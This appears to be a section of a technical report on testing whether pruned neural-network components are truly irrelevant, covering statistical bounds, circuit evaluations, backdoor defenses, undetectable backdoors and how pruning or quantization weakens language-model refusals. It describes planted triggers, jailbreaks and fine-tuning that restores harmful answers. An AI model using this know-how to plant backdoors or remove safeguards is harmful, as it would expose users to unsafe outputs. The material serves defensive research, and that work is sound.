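As before, Δ(x) is the size of the change on input x, which is never negative. R is the largest density ratio between the two distributions. For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The same steps apply if we replace Δ with a function that is 1 when the change exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise, so the share of failing inputs also grows by at most a factor of R.

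Unit c shows that the bound can be exact. On uniform inputs between 0 and 1, as calculated earlier, c is active 0.5% of the time and has a mean effect of 0.0017. If the new inputs are instead uniform over the corner where x1 and x2 are both at least 0.9, R is 100, because the corner has 1% of the original area. The corner also contains every input that activates c, so both figures grow by the full factor of 100, to 50% and 0.167. With a tolerance of 0.01, the original claim about the mean effect would hold under any shift with R up to 6.

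| Established under P | What follows under Q |
|---|---|
| Change at most ε on every input in D | The same, as long as Q stays inside D |
| Mean change at most ε | Mean change at most R × ε |
| Change above ε on at most 1% of inputs | Change above ε on at most R × 1% of inputs |
| No difference in average score | Nothing |

The last row offers no protection against a shift in inputs, because gains and losses that cancel on the test prompts may not cancel on the new ones. Suppose half of the test prompts are prose and half are code, and pruning corrects 10% of the prose answers and spoils 10% of the code answers. Average accuracy stays the same. If users then send only code, pruning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though R is only 2.

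With language models, the bound is most useful when the new prompts are of the same kinds as the test prompts but in different proportions. If code made up 1% of the test prompts and makes up half of the new ones, R is 50, provided the code itself is similar. If the test prompts contained no code, R is infinite and the bound is useless.

If no change can exceed B, the mean change can be bounded even when some inputs are of an untested kind. When a fraction η of the new inputs is of an untested kind and the rest still follow P, the mean change is at most (1 − η)·E_P[Δ] + η·B. For unit c, with B = 1 and η = 0.01, the mean could rise from 0.0017 to at most 0.0117.

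### How many samples a claim about rare failures needs

Agreement on one input is very weak evidence, because a circuit can give the same value as the full model on that input while computing a vastly different function (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026).

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from P and finds no change above the tolerance. If the true failure rate were u, this would happen with probability (1 − u)^n. That probability drops to 5% when u is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n draws without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

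There is a 61% chance that all 100 of a tester's samples miss unit c's active region. The tester can then conclude only that the failure rate is below 3%, which is true. After the shift to the corner, the bound becomes 100 × 3% = 300%, which rules nothing out, and the actual failure rate is 50%. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% after a shift with R = 50, the tester must show that the rate before the shift is below 0.02%, which takes 15,000 samples without a failure.

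A tester who also wants to know how large the changes get can put an upper bound on a percentile. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, prove a formula for this. The tester sorts the n changes by size and takes the k-th smallest, where k is slightly higher than the percentile requires:

```
k = n · (percentile + margin), rounded up

Pr[ k-th smallest change ≥ true percentile ]  =  Pr[ Binomial(n, percentile) ≤ k − 1 ]
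```

The bound fails only if at least k of the draws fall below the true percentile, and the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution. These sample sizes follow from the formula:

| Percentile | Margin (percentage points) | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 1 | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.5 | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 | 99.9% | 31,236 |

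In the first row, k is 59, so the bound is the largest change in the sample. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 5%. A smaller margin gives a tighter bound but takes more samples, and no number of samples can bound the maximum change over all inputs.

### Looking at the worst inputs instead of the average

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used percentiles and maxima to evaluate three published circuits. One is the IOI circuit from the previous section. The "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model with only attention heads, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

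Each trial ran the circuit on one prompt and resampled the values outside the circuit from another. In the main experiment, the second prompt could be any prompt. In a second experiment, the two prompts matched more closely, as in the original studies of these circuits. For example, both IOI prompts mentioned the same place and object. The table gives the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit over a million pairs.

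| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Any pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched pairs are the fairer test, and they show that an average can hide extreme cases. The worst IOI pair was 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the worst prompts, where Jacob gives a necklace to someone, the model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

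The largest KL divergences for unmatched pairs need checking, because the circuit still ranks the right name first in two of the ten worst IOI pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

Eight of the ten worst matched IOI prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are normally inactive but become active when a romantic object appears. They didn't identify any such parts. The other two prompts involve a basketball, so romance explains at best some of the failures.

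In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs took the values for components outside the circuit from the same prompt, a function with a parameter named "file". The circuit then output "file", which did not occur in its own input. Components outside the circuit can therefore carry an answer to the output. But this is spoofing, the insertion of false information, so it doesn't show that the intact model needs those components.

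The greater-than circuit did much better. Its ten worst unmatched pairs had late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers. In all ten, the circuit and the model had the same top answer.

Even this search covers only inputs the templates can generate. The dataset has only eight objects, so the search can't test how the IOI circuit behaves on any others.

### Components that matter for only some kinds of text

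A test can leave out a whole kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of the language model Llama 2-7B, which is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia text, where it concentrates its attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing to its output. Removing the head causes a significant drop in performance in some contexts and has no effect in others. A tester who used only Wikipedia text could wrongly declare the head irrelevant to code, no matter how many samples they drew.

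*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that the earlier experiments removed one head at a time and proposes removing all the dormant heads together while the model does a realistic task. It also argues for looking at both a head's output and its attention weights, because a head can be inactive in more than one way.

Pruning methods face the same problem because they score components on a small sample of text (calibration data). *GPrune-LLM* (2026) reports that neurons differ in how much their importance rankings change when the calibration data come from another source. Its method groups neurons that respond similarly to this change and rescores the groups for which the calibration data are an unreliable signal. A cautious way to make an irrelevance claim is to score every component on text from several sources and exclude from the claim any that ranks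 high on at least one.

### Circuits that stay the same when the dataset changes

The examples used to find a circuit also affect the result, and swapping a few of them can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
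2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as "in" if it is included in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error. Certify it as "out" if it is excluded in more than a share τ.
4. Abstain on every other component, and leave it out of the final circuit.

The certificate covers any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

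```
r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down
```

Suppose someone adds r examples. The random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r, and in that case the discovery method receives the same kind of subset as before. The share of votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r, so it stays at or above one half if τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula.

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. With these values, log(0.55)/log(0.6) is 1.17, so the certificate covers a change to one example. With p = 0.99, it covers changes to 59 examples, but each run keeps only about 1% of the examples, so the dataset has to be large.

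The theorem in the paper states that the decision itself stays the same, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a discovery method includes a component unless one particular image is in the dataset. Without that image, the component gets every vote. Adding the image reduces its share to 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the procedure abstains.

"Certified out" means that the discovery method reliably leaves a component out, which doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant. Suppose the method keeps the unit of the toy network with the highest average activation. Unit c's activation never exceeds unit a's, so the method never picks c, whatever the dataset. Unit c is therefore certified out for any number of changes, even though it supplies half of the output when both inputs are 1.

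Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on shifted data. They found circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101 for the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then tested these circuits on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and OOD-CV, which contains objects in unusual poses and settings. They also found circuits in GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and tested them on a shifted set, such as IOI-Hard, a more difficult version of the IOI task.

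| Shifted test data | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| IOI | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| IOI-Hard | 79% | 85% | 91% |

A circuit that scores 87 percentage points higher than the full model doesn't reproduce the full model's behavior. The image scores are high partly because each class has its own circuit, tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The results also use the circuit size that did best on each test set, which someone with unfamiliar data couldn't know in advance.

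The ImageNet-A result is evidence against declaring the components outside a certified circuit irrelevant. The accuracies of the circuit and the full model differ by 87 points, so removing everything outside the circuit changes the model's answer on at least 87% of the images, averaged over classes. The certified circuits may well capture each class better than ordinary ones do, and they were also smaller.

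### Testing a circuit on variants of its task

A more direct test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determines the right answer. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one box. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated sequence.

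One study compared the circuits found on each variant in 136 pairs of variants across three models. A transfer failed if the circuit found on one variant was less faithful on the other than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
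| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures are probably small, but others are not. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. The rest of that model can therefore almost be ignored when the answer comes first in the list, but it matters a lot when the answer comes eighth.

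Rai and colleagues also ran the discovery method on a half-and-half mixture of arithmetic and entity binding tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Only 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were in neither of the separate circuits, so the method had mostly merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

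Rai and colleagues treat this merging as a defect, and it is one in an explanation, because a high score conceals that the circuit contains two mechanisms. They propose sorting the examples into groups and finding a circuit for each group. However, someone who wants to discard the rest of the model needs the merged circuit. A circuit found on a mixture of everything the model will receive is larger and harder to interpret, but the claim that the remaining components are irrelevant then covers more inputs.

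### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Researchers disagree about what these structural differences show. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the differences can be mostly artifacts of the search. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words from four frequency bands and a control group. Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from repeated extractions on the same band, which looks like specialization for rare or common words.

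Adding the connections found in only one band to those shared by all the circuits raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Only 1% to 2% of these single-band connections reappeared consistently when the search was repeated. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers that use one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests separated the two rules.

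Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report nearly the reverse, where the same component performs its function in different ways. They traced which signals cause each attention head in GPT-2 small to attend where it does. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) split into two groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups, but the signals it receives in one have a negative cosine similarity with those it receives in the other, so their directions are nearly unrelated or opposed.

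When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. (Franco and colleagues generated these descriptions of the signals with a language model and call them suggestive.) Deleting one of those earlier heads could therefore affect the two kinds of sentence very differently, even though a list of important components would look much the same for both.

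These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues state that their tests don't cover differences between features inside a component, which are the differences Franco and colleagues found. The results of Rai and colleagues also agree with theirs on the one kind of task they share, since all nine pairs of sequence completion variants transferred both ways. Changing how common the words are seems to matter less than changing the answer's position.

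Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, go further and argue that a task usually has no single circuit. They penalized their circuit search when it reused connections, and found two IOI circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each circuit answers every test prompt correctly when everything outside it is set to zero. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, and 11 appeared in all of them.

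Chen and colleagues conclude that the model runs many overlapping mechanisms at once, but some of their circuits may find the right answer in a way that the intact model doesn't rely on. Their smallest circuit is probably an example. Its three connections lead from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally suppresses the right name. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, so it counts the repeated name twice and suppresses it twice.

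We can test an irrelevance claim without settling this dispute over whether the mechanism is the same. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the more common words got 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right, while the intact model got at least 92.9%. The connections outside those circuits therefore can't be ignored when the words are rarer.

Circuit structure may still help predict how well a whole model handles changed inputs. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers on how well the circuit for each class keeps its shape across image styles while staying distinct from the circuits for other classes. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a common measure of similarity between activations. Banerjee and colleagues assume a general link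 between the score and accuracy, and test it by experiment. A high score is a reason to trust one model over another when the inputs change, but it doesn't identify components that are safe to remove.

### Components that act only on a trigger

In the extreme case, a component matters only on inputs that no ordinary test contains. A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. If the trigger is a specific sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, three random tokens match it about once in 10^14 tries.

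In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning, an early defense that uses this dormancy. It removes the neurons with the lowest activation on clean inputs, in the hope that they serve only the backdoor, and then trains the model further on clean data. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes fine-pruning as a representative defense.

Unit c, for example, is nearly always off, but it doubles the output when both inputs are 1. Pruning c for its low activation wrongly treats it as irrelevant if the doubling is part of what the network should do, but repairs the network if an attacker added that behavior. We can't tell from clean data which of these is true.

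The defense fails when the backdoor shares neurons with normal behavior, because there is then no dormant part to remove. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found this when testing the pruning step on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The test removed the least active neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. In three settings, the backdoor worked as often as before. In the others, its success rate fell by at most 28 points, and the largest drops varied so much between runs that they may be noise.

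*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reports a similar result for a backdoor that stays inactive until a later model update. Once the backdoor was active, pruning weakened it only at levels that also substantially damaged normal performance.

Searching more directly for the responsible neurons helps only partly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimated how a trigger would change the network's internal values and used the estimate to choose which neurons to prune. In two of the tests, the backdoors still worked 70% and 56% of the time. Further training restored normal accuracy but often revived the backdoor, in one case to a 100% success rate.

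Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that defenses based on further training dominated the research by September 2025. They say that pruning often fails to identify the right parameters, but is easier to interpret and works better when data is scarce. Their pruning method learns which parameters serve the backdoor and which serve the main task, and it performed about as well as the best training-based defenses.

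### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one using only queries. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two even when given the model's complete description, including every weight. The paper constructs backdoors of both kinds under standard cryptographic assumptions.

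The white-box result means that no fast algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honest one. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored model as free of such trigger inputs, so if it is also fast, it must return "unknown" for almost every honest model too.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the original white-box construction applies only to single-layer networks with random weights from a known distribution, whereas a pretrained model has fixed weights that don't come from such a distribution. Another construction covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. The 2026 paper targets pretrained image classifiers with many layers.

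*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property, under which no test could reliably distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power. Whether a network has inputs that trigger a large change depends only on its weights. If the two kinds of model have almost the same distribution of weights, honest models must have such inputs almost as often as backdoored ones, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where to find them.

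## Deciding whether a safety-relevant mechanism may be pruned

Backdoor triggers are an extreme case of a wider problem. The inputs on which safety behavior matters most are rare in ordinary use, and some people deliberately search for them. The inputs an irrelevance claim has to cover therefore depend on how the claim will be used.

An engineer may want to delete a component that might support a safeguard, such as refusing dangerous requests. A safety team may want to delete a component that supports a hazard, such as the ability to write malware. An auditor may want to leave a component out of an audit or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use).

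| Decision | Claim it needs | What a backup does |
|---|---|---|
| Delete parts that may support a safeguard | With the whole list deleted, the safeguard still works on every input in the domain | Helps, as long as it stays in the model |
| Delete parts that support a hazard | Nothing left in the model can produce the hazard on any input in the domain | Defeats the deletion |
| Leave parts out of an audit | The safety conclusion holds for all values the omitted parts can take together | Needs auditing if anyone may later delete the part it backs up |

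The toy network shows how much these claims differ. Deleting unit a leaves the output unchanged because b takes over. If the output is a safeguard, deleting a is harmless but leaves b without a backup.

Suppose instead that any output above 0.5 is a hazard. Deleting a alone then does not reduce the hazard. Deleting both a and b leaves 10c, which still exceeds 0.5 on 0.125% of inputs, near the corner where x1 and x2 are both 1. The hazard disappears only when c is deleted too. An ablation that reduces a hazard proves that the deleted part contributed to it, but the safety team needs to know that all the remaining parts are irrelevant to it.

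A component left out of an audit still runs in the model. Someone who left out unit a because it is removable would find b, d and e at 0 on every input and conclude that the output is 10c, when it is really x1 + 10c. The auditor can safely omit b, d and e only while a is present. If an engineer later deletes a, unit b carries most of the output and the audit no longer describes the network.

### Deleting a hazard

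Experiments on language models have reduced hazards without eliminating them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned a very small share of the weights in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's refusals), and kept most of their general abilities.

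However, the remaining weights were still relevant to the hazard. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the form of harmful content but no usable substance. Orgad and colleagues also found that pruned models refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. They describe their results as insight rather than a defense ready for use.

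A second method, in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), cut the share of unsafe answers from 22.8% to below 2%, while a utility score fell from 8.07 to about 7. On two larger models, the unsafe share fell from 24.2% and 15.8% to about 4%. These are large improvements, but at a rate of 2%, a million prompts like those in the test would still produce 20,000 unsafe answers. The result therefore supports the claim that the pruned models give unsafe answers less often, but not that they have lost the ability to give them.

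What the claim has to cover also depends on who can change the weights. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, the claim has to cover the inputs users can send. If it publishes the weights, the claim also has to cover every version someone could make by fine-tuning, and the experiments so far give no reason to believe this broader claim.

### What compression does to refusal

Refusal can rest on a small share of a model's units, so pruning can weaken it while leaving other abilities nearly intact. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025). They started from a method that chooses which channels (columns of the weight matrices) to skip for each batch of prompts. Their version first compares the model's internal activity on the batch with activity recorded on harmful and harmless prompts. If it is closer to the harmful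 records, their version protects a reserve of channels from pruning.

They tested it on prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of adversarial requests, with a pruning ratio of 30%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the refusal rates were:

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Pruning with protected channels | 0.57 |
| The same pruning method without protection | 0.38 |
| Random pruning | 0.32 |

The 50% improvement the paper reports comes from the ratio of 0.57 to 0.38. Protection clearly helps, but the pruned model still fell well short of the original. Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model's decisions as correct and report a false acceptance rate of 25% with protection and 31% without, though they give 22% and 35% in the text for the same comparison. All four rates are far above any tolerance a developer would set for a safeguard.

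They also warn against overinterpreting a fall in toxicity at high pruning ratios, because a model that has lost its fluency may write text that a classifier rates as less toxic. The same caution applies to measuring whether a hazard is gone.

Deleting whole layers does more damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The share of 100 unsafe prompts that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Nobody would deploy these models as they were, since they had also lost almost all their ability to do arithmetic problems or call software tools. Engineers normally retrain a pruned model, and here the retraining data decided how much refusal came back:

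| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unpruned | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pruned and retrained without safety examples | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pruned and retrained on an equal mix of tasks | 75% | 21% | 77% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pruned and retrained on a mix chosen by a planning algorithm | 43% | 8% | 68% |

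The balanced score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. For Qwen, it changed by only one point while refusal of unsafe prompts fell by almost half. Claiming that pruning and retraining "preserved safety" would therefore be false, but readers can see this only if the two rates are reported separately. Some developers might still prefer the pruned and retrained model, because the original refused half of all harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

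### Good averages and lost safeguards

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a compressed model that still writes good answers also keeps its safeguards, using 51 combinations of model and number format. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so it changes all the weights slightly instead of removing some.

In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. When a second AI judge relabeled 11,470 of the answers, none of the nine combinations changed category. Several measurements of the models' internal activity barely distinguished the dangerous combinations from the harmless ones, so inspecting the compressed model could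 not replace testing its refusals.

This evidence concerns quantization, and pruning may be worse. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons of the methods on language models, and pruning was riskier in both.

Averages also hide losses on rare inputs. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. The X-ray data had 44,625 training images with no disease and 88 of the rarest condition. For each condition, they recorded how many weights they could prune before its average precision fell by 20%. Rare conditions generally reached that point with less pruning than common ones, across all four pruning methods and both network designs. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a network learns common conditions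 in several redundant ways and rare ones in few.

Rarity does not always predict the loss. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked them factual questions. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 38–40% of its correct answers about well-known and moderately known subjects when they removed 5% of its layers, but only 19% of those about obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

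The gap between the average and the individual answers did hold up. Even at mild settings that barely affected the usual metrics, 22–35% of the original Llama model's correct answers became wrong, so other answers must have improved to compensate. In a test of gender stereotypes, one pruned model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 points for men and fell by about 9 for women, while the overall score hardly moved. A tester who cares about a particular group of inputs therefore has to measure that group separately, because the effect on it can't be inferred from the average or the group's size.

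### Training a safeguard to depend on more units

Developers can also make the safeguard sturdier. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tuned four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters while gradually switching off units that supported refusal, so the rest of the model had to learn to refuse without those units. At the end, the researchers switched them back on.

They then simulated an attacker who disables such units, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or nothing useful) to 1. Across the four models, the scores fell from 0.71–0.81 before the training to 0.11–0.33 after it. Average success rates for ten ways of rewording harmful requests also fell, from 42–69% to 13–33%, although the training data contained none of those rewordings. The models refused at most 4% of harmless prompts. Two of the models remained fairly exposed to one of the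 other attacks, with scores of about 0.4. The evaluation did not cover attackers who fine-tune the model.

This training in effect builds backups deliberately, which helps the safeguard but makes the usual evidence for pruning more misleading. Someone who ablated the original units one at a time would probably find that none of them mattered much to refusal any more, and could then delete them all along with some of their replacements. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested deliberate attacks, so how ordinary compression affects these models is still unknown.

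### An evidence standard

The following steps are a reasonable minimum before deleting anything on which a safeguard may depend.

1. **Write the claim.** List every component to delete, what replaces it, the measure of behavior and the tolerance. Set one limit for harmful requests that the pruned model newly answers and another for harmless ones that it newly refuses. Check the measure too. Dhoka and colleagues found that their refusal detector had overlooked refusals written with a typographic apostrophe, which one of their models used.
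2. **Define the domain.** Use limits that software can check, such as the length of the prompt, the languages and the tools available. If strangers can use the model, the domain includes prompts that they design to break it.
3. **Search for counterexamples.** Run the intact and pruned models side by side, and look for prompts that only the intact one refuses. Include rewordings, rare languages and long conversations, and let an automated search or a paid team work on the most promising prompts.
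4. **Test the deletions jointly.** Remove the whole list at once. If the goal is to delete a hazard, also try to bring it back, including by fine-tuning.
5. **Get a certificate where possible.** This may be feasible for a small classifier that screens requests, even if it isn't for the language model behind it.
6. **Check that the shipped model is the tested one.** Experimenters usually overwrite a component's output, while engineers delete its weights, renumber the layers and convert the file. The two versions should give the same outputs up to rounding error.
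7. **Retest after any retraining.** New weights make a new model, and earlier results no longer apply to it.
8. **Check inputs while the model runs.** Send any input outside the domain to the intact model, or decline to process it.
9. **Keep a way back.** Store the original weights, decide in advance which findings would trigger a return to them, and practice the switch.

European aviation guidance contains a requirement much like the sixth. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, both a concept paper from the EU's aviation safety agency and a planned industry standard call for developers to confirm that a machine-learning model keeps its trained performance on the equipment that will run it.

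Current methods can supply most of the items on this list for a large language model. The written claim, the comparison of the shipped and tested models, the retest and the rollback need only discipline and computing time, although a developer who has published the weights can't fully roll back because they can't recall the copies. The counterexample search and the joint tests are also practical, but they can only refute the claim, not prove it. Current methods can't produce the certificate for a whole model of that size, as earlier sections explained.

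A runtime check allows a component to be pruned for some inputs and kept for others. In the toy network, unit c is provably irrelevant when neither x1 nor x2 exceeds 0.9. An engineer could use a network without c in those cases and the original network in the rest, and the combined system would be correct on all inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, 19% of them would go to the slower original network. A tighter check, whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, would send only 0.5% there. But c computes that same sum, so the check would take about as much computation as the unit it replaces.

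Software can exactly enforce a length limit or a list of permitted characters on prompts to a language model, but it can only estimate whether a prompt is "like the ones we tested". A detector that makes this estimate makes mistakes, and an attacker can look for prompts that get past it. Patel and colleagues use a detector of this kind, which compares internal activity to decide when to trigger protection, and they acknowledge that it may miss unsafe inputs.

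### What 10,000 unchanged refusals show

Suppose a developer prunes a model and tests it on 10,000 harmful prompts that the original refuses, and the pruned model also refuses them all. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of lost refusals is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If users send a million such requests a day, this result is consistent with the pruned model answering anywhere from 0 to 300 a day that the original would have refused.

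The bound weakens quickly when the conditions behind it fail:

| Situation | Upper bound on lost refusals | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent prompts, no changes | 0.03% | 300 |
| The same, but 3 refusals changed | 0.08% | 775 |
| The detector notices only half of all changes | 0.06% | 600 |
| Some kinds of request are up to 10 times as common among users as in the test | 0.3% | 3,000 |
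| The prompts are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times | up to 3% | up to 30,000 |

The last row applies if all versions of a request succeed or fail together, because the test then contains only 100 independent cases. Benchmarks often consist of reworded requests, so counting each version as a separate case is a common way to overstate the sample size.

All of these figures also hold only if the test prompts resemble the requests that users will send, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million gets past the pruned model, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a person who finds it can send it repeatedly and post it online. The 0.03% bound doesn't apply to such attacks, and the search for counterexamples is more informative about them than the random sample.

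The bound tightens only in proportion to the number of prompts tested. To show that pruning removes the refusal for fewer than one request in a million, the developer would need to test three million independent prompts and find no lost refusals.

### Dead and deactivated code in aircraft

Aviation has dealt with apparently useless parts for decades. Its main software standard is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives guidance on following it in *AC 20-115D*. Developers must write tests from the software's requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests ran.

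Code that never ran during the tests could be useless, but NASA's software handbook lists four possible explanations, and each calls for action:

- The code does something essential that nobody wrote down as a requirement.
- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code is dead, meaning that no requirement calls for it and the software doesn't need it.
- The code is deactivated, meaning that someone left it in on purpose but it should not run in this configuration.

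Only dead code is a candidate for deletion. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, an article in the trade magazine Mobility Engineering Tech, explains that no justification for leaving dead code as it is is acceptable under the standard. NASA advises removing it where possible, because it makes software harder to understand and maintain and can produce unexpected results. A draft by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages, adds that dead code can give an intruder a target to jump to, and that code believed to be dead sometimes runs.

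Developers may keep deactivated code under certain conditions. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the current edition of the standard, they must trace the code to requirements, declare it in their plans and design a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident. They normally have to develop it as carefully as the rest of the code, though the rules may be looser for code that no configuration will ever run.

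A component that showed no effect in an ablation test is like code that no test ran. The first two explanations on NASA's list are at least as likely for a neural network as for conventional software, since nobody writes a complete list of what a language model should do and no test covers all of it. A backup component resembles deactivated code, except that nobody planned it and nothing controls when it switches on.

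Aviation's rule against dead code does not support deleting neurons that merely look idle. An avionics developer can check whether a line of code traces to a requirement, and can often show from the program's structure that no input reaches it. No neuron has a requirement attached, so the lack of one can't show which neurons are unneeded. The nearest equivalent to a proof that code is dead is a certificate that a unit is always off, and nobody can produce one for most units in large models.

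### Whether unproved parts should stay

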